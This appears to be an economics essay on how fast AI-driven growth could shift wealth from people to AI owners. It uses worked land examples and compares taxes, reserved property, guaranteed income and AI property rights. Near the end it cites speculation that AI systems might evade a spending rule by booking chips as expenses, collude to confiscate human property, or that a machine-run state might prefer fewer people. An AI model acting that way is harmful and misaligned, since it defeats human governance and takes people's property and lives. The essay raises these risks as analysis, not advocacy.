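The data show little sign of this shift so far. Labour's share of income is about 60 percent, according to Patel's interview, and economists disagree about whether it has fallen in the past 20 to 30 years. Imas cites work by Atkinson that finds no fall if statisticians use the same accounting rules throughout. Trammell and Patel cite a US figure that suggests more of a change. In private business outside farming, capital's share has reached 44 percent, which leaves 56 percent for labour. Capital's share of the whole economy is lower and has risen less.

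Effects on jobs were also hard to find in June 2026. Imas said they were barely visible in the Yale Budget Lab's figures. Hiring of junior software developers had dropped a little below its trend, while demand for senior ones had, if anything, increased. The share of Americans of prime working age who had jobs was higher than at any time except around 2000.

This stability supports the view that labour is still a bottleneck, but it is weak evidence of how long that will last. In one example from Korinek and Suh, wages rise steadily until shortly before they fall by 85 percent.

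### An example with plentiful land and with scarce land

Suppose machines do all the work, so that people live on what they own. AI owners start with 1 percent of all capital. Capital earns 20 percent a year, of which people save a tenth and AI owners nine tenths. With plentiful land, human wealth grows at 2 percent a year and AI owners' wealth at 18 percent. This 16-point gap is the return multiplied by the difference in saving rates, so with a return of 5 percent, the same habits would produce a gap of only 4 points. Differences in patience therefore matter much more when growth is fast.

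Suppose instead that the amount of land is fixed and rent is a fifth of output. People own all the land, never sell it, and spend all the rent. Capital again earns 20 percent at first, but the return falls as more machines share the same land. In both cases, the number of people stays the same and incomes are shown as multiples of their starting level.

| Year | Plentiful land: human share of income | Average human income | Scarce land: human share of income | Average human income | Income of a person without land |
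|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 | 99% | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 64% | 1.6 | 76% | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 3% | 2.7 | 30% | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 7.4 | 20% | 32 | 0.95 |

With plentiful land, people lose almost all of their share while their incomes rise sevenfold. With scarce land, people on average keep a far larger share and have far higher incomes, because AI owners need the land and pay ever higher rents for it. But a person who owns stock and no land is slightly poorer after a century than at the start, and is still getting poorer.

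That person's income depends on whether they save fast enough to make up for the falling return. In the long run it falls if

their saving rate < land's share of output × AI owners' saving rate.

In the example, the limit is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18 percent, and people save only 10 percent. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources receive about 5 percent of income today. With that share, the limit would be 4.5 percent, so even landless people would keep getting richer. The human share would settle at 5 percent instead of 20 percent.

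Landowners also get the good result only if they never sell. AI owners who spend so little would value future rent more highly than people do, so they would make generous offers for the land. Anyone who sold would then get the result in the last column of the table.

### Taxes, transfers and reserved property

Some policies change how fast different fortunes grow, while others only redistribute what that growth produces.

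| Policy | Effect on the growth gap |
|---|---|
| Flat tax on wealth or spending, paid out as cash that people spend | None |
| Tax that takes a larger fraction from larger fortunes | Narrows it |
| Inheritance tax | Narrows it between families, but does not affect AI owners |
| Minimum spending rule | Narrows it |
| Land reserved for people | None, but it sets a floor under the human share |
| Guaranteed income | None, unless people save it |
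| Shares for everyone | None, unless people reinvest the dividends |

In the example with plentiful land, a government would have to take about 89 percent of AI owners' income to close the gap completely. Trammell and Patel recommend a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital, though they accept that it would slow growth. In a note added in January, they say that a flat tax on spending, with the revenue shared equally, would not slow growth but would still let the fastest-growing fortunes eventually dominate.

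Albrecht objects that workers would pay much of a capital tax. Suppose savers require a 4 percent return after tax, capital wears out at 10 percent a year, and a new tax takes half of the net return. Investment falls until capital earns 8 percent before tax. With a typical capital share of one third, the capital stock shrinks by about 31 percent and wages fall by 12 percent. Even if workers received all the revenue, they would be slightly worse off.

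This is a good reason not to impose such a tax while most people live on wages. The objection is much weaker in the economy Trammell and Patel describe, where people have little or no wage income to lose. Slower growth would still be a drawback, but in a fast-growing economy a small tax could support everyone. Albrecht's calculation also assumes that savers accept no drop in their return, however rich they become, whereas Caballero's wealthy owners accept lower returns.

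Fast growth makes it easier to move capital abroad. At a return of 5 percent, an investor who starts with equal amounts in two countries and sends all new investment to one needs about a decade to have twice as much there as in the other. At a return of 100 percent, this takes a year. A country that undercut the others could soon outgrow them, and they might then be too weak to punish it.

Inheritance taxes discourage saving less than other taxes on capital, since about half of what people leave is money they did not live long enough to spend. But Mowshowitz points out that inheritance taxes raise nothing from owners who do not die. An AI that owns capital could run for centuries without leaving an estate.

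US charitable foundations already face a minimum spending rule, generally 5 percent of their assets a year. At a return of 20 percent, a foundation that spent only the minimum would still grow by 15 percent. A rule strict enough to close the gap in the example would make AI owners spend nine tenths of their income. Mowshowitz expects such a rule to cause enormous waste. The rule would also be easy to evade, because an AI system could count new chips as living expenses even though they increase its earning power.

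One of Korinek's proposals is to reserve some property for people. The example suggests that land and energy would be the best choice, since machines need them and nobody can make more. Taxing the full rental value of land would have almost the same effect, even if AI owners owned all the land. After 100 years, the tax would raise about 31 times the economy's original output. But it cannot raise more than land earns, so at today's resource share it would raise about 5 percent of income.

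Reserved land works only if people cannot sell it, and the same is true of giving everyone shares. If people can sell their shares, some will spend the proceeds and have no investment left to grow. Imas still prefers shares to a guaranteed income, because relying on a monthly payment leaves people dependent on whoever is in power. But it is hard to choose which companies' shares to give them. Trammell suggests that governments use a broad tax to buy the shares on the market.

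A guaranteed income could start much sooner and would protect people's absolute position directly. Korinek notes that technology may lower its cost by making necessities cheaper. Scarce land would work against this, so the payment would have to rise with the price of food and housing.

Korinek and Suh show that slowing automation, or reserving jobs such as priest and judge for people, could raise wages for as long as the restrictions last. People would then have more income to save, though the economy would produce somewhat less. Trammell expects restrictions on who may be a judge or legislator to disappear eventually, because political systems run by AI would outcompete the others.

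All these policies require that people still control their governments. Trammell and Patel suggest that voters could keep some power even if they had no economic value, because ordinary people could still cause great destruction. This seems a poor safeguard. A reader replied that an engineered virus threatens people far more than it threatens a state that runs on machines, and that such a state would have good reason to prefer a smaller population.

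### Property rights for AI

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems property and contract rights, partly to prevent conflict with people. An AI system that trades with people would lose future profits if it fought them. Mowshowitz adds that, as a practical matter, AI systems would find it hard to do business at all without property rights.

Economic rights would let AI systems keep their gains from the growth gap, though the rights would not cause the gap. In the example with plentiful land, AI owners who started with 1 percent of capital would have about 97 percent after 50 years without breaking any law. By then they might no longer need to trade with people, and they would have less reason to keep the peace. Mowshowitz thinks AI owners might eventually work together to confiscate human property while respecting one another's.

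Limited rights could avoid some of this. A law might let AI systems own money, machines and companies but not land or energy sources, which they would have to rent from people. Each side would then have something the other needed. The AI systems would still accumulate nearly all other wealth, but in the scarce-land example people would keep a fifth of total income for as long as they could enforce the law.
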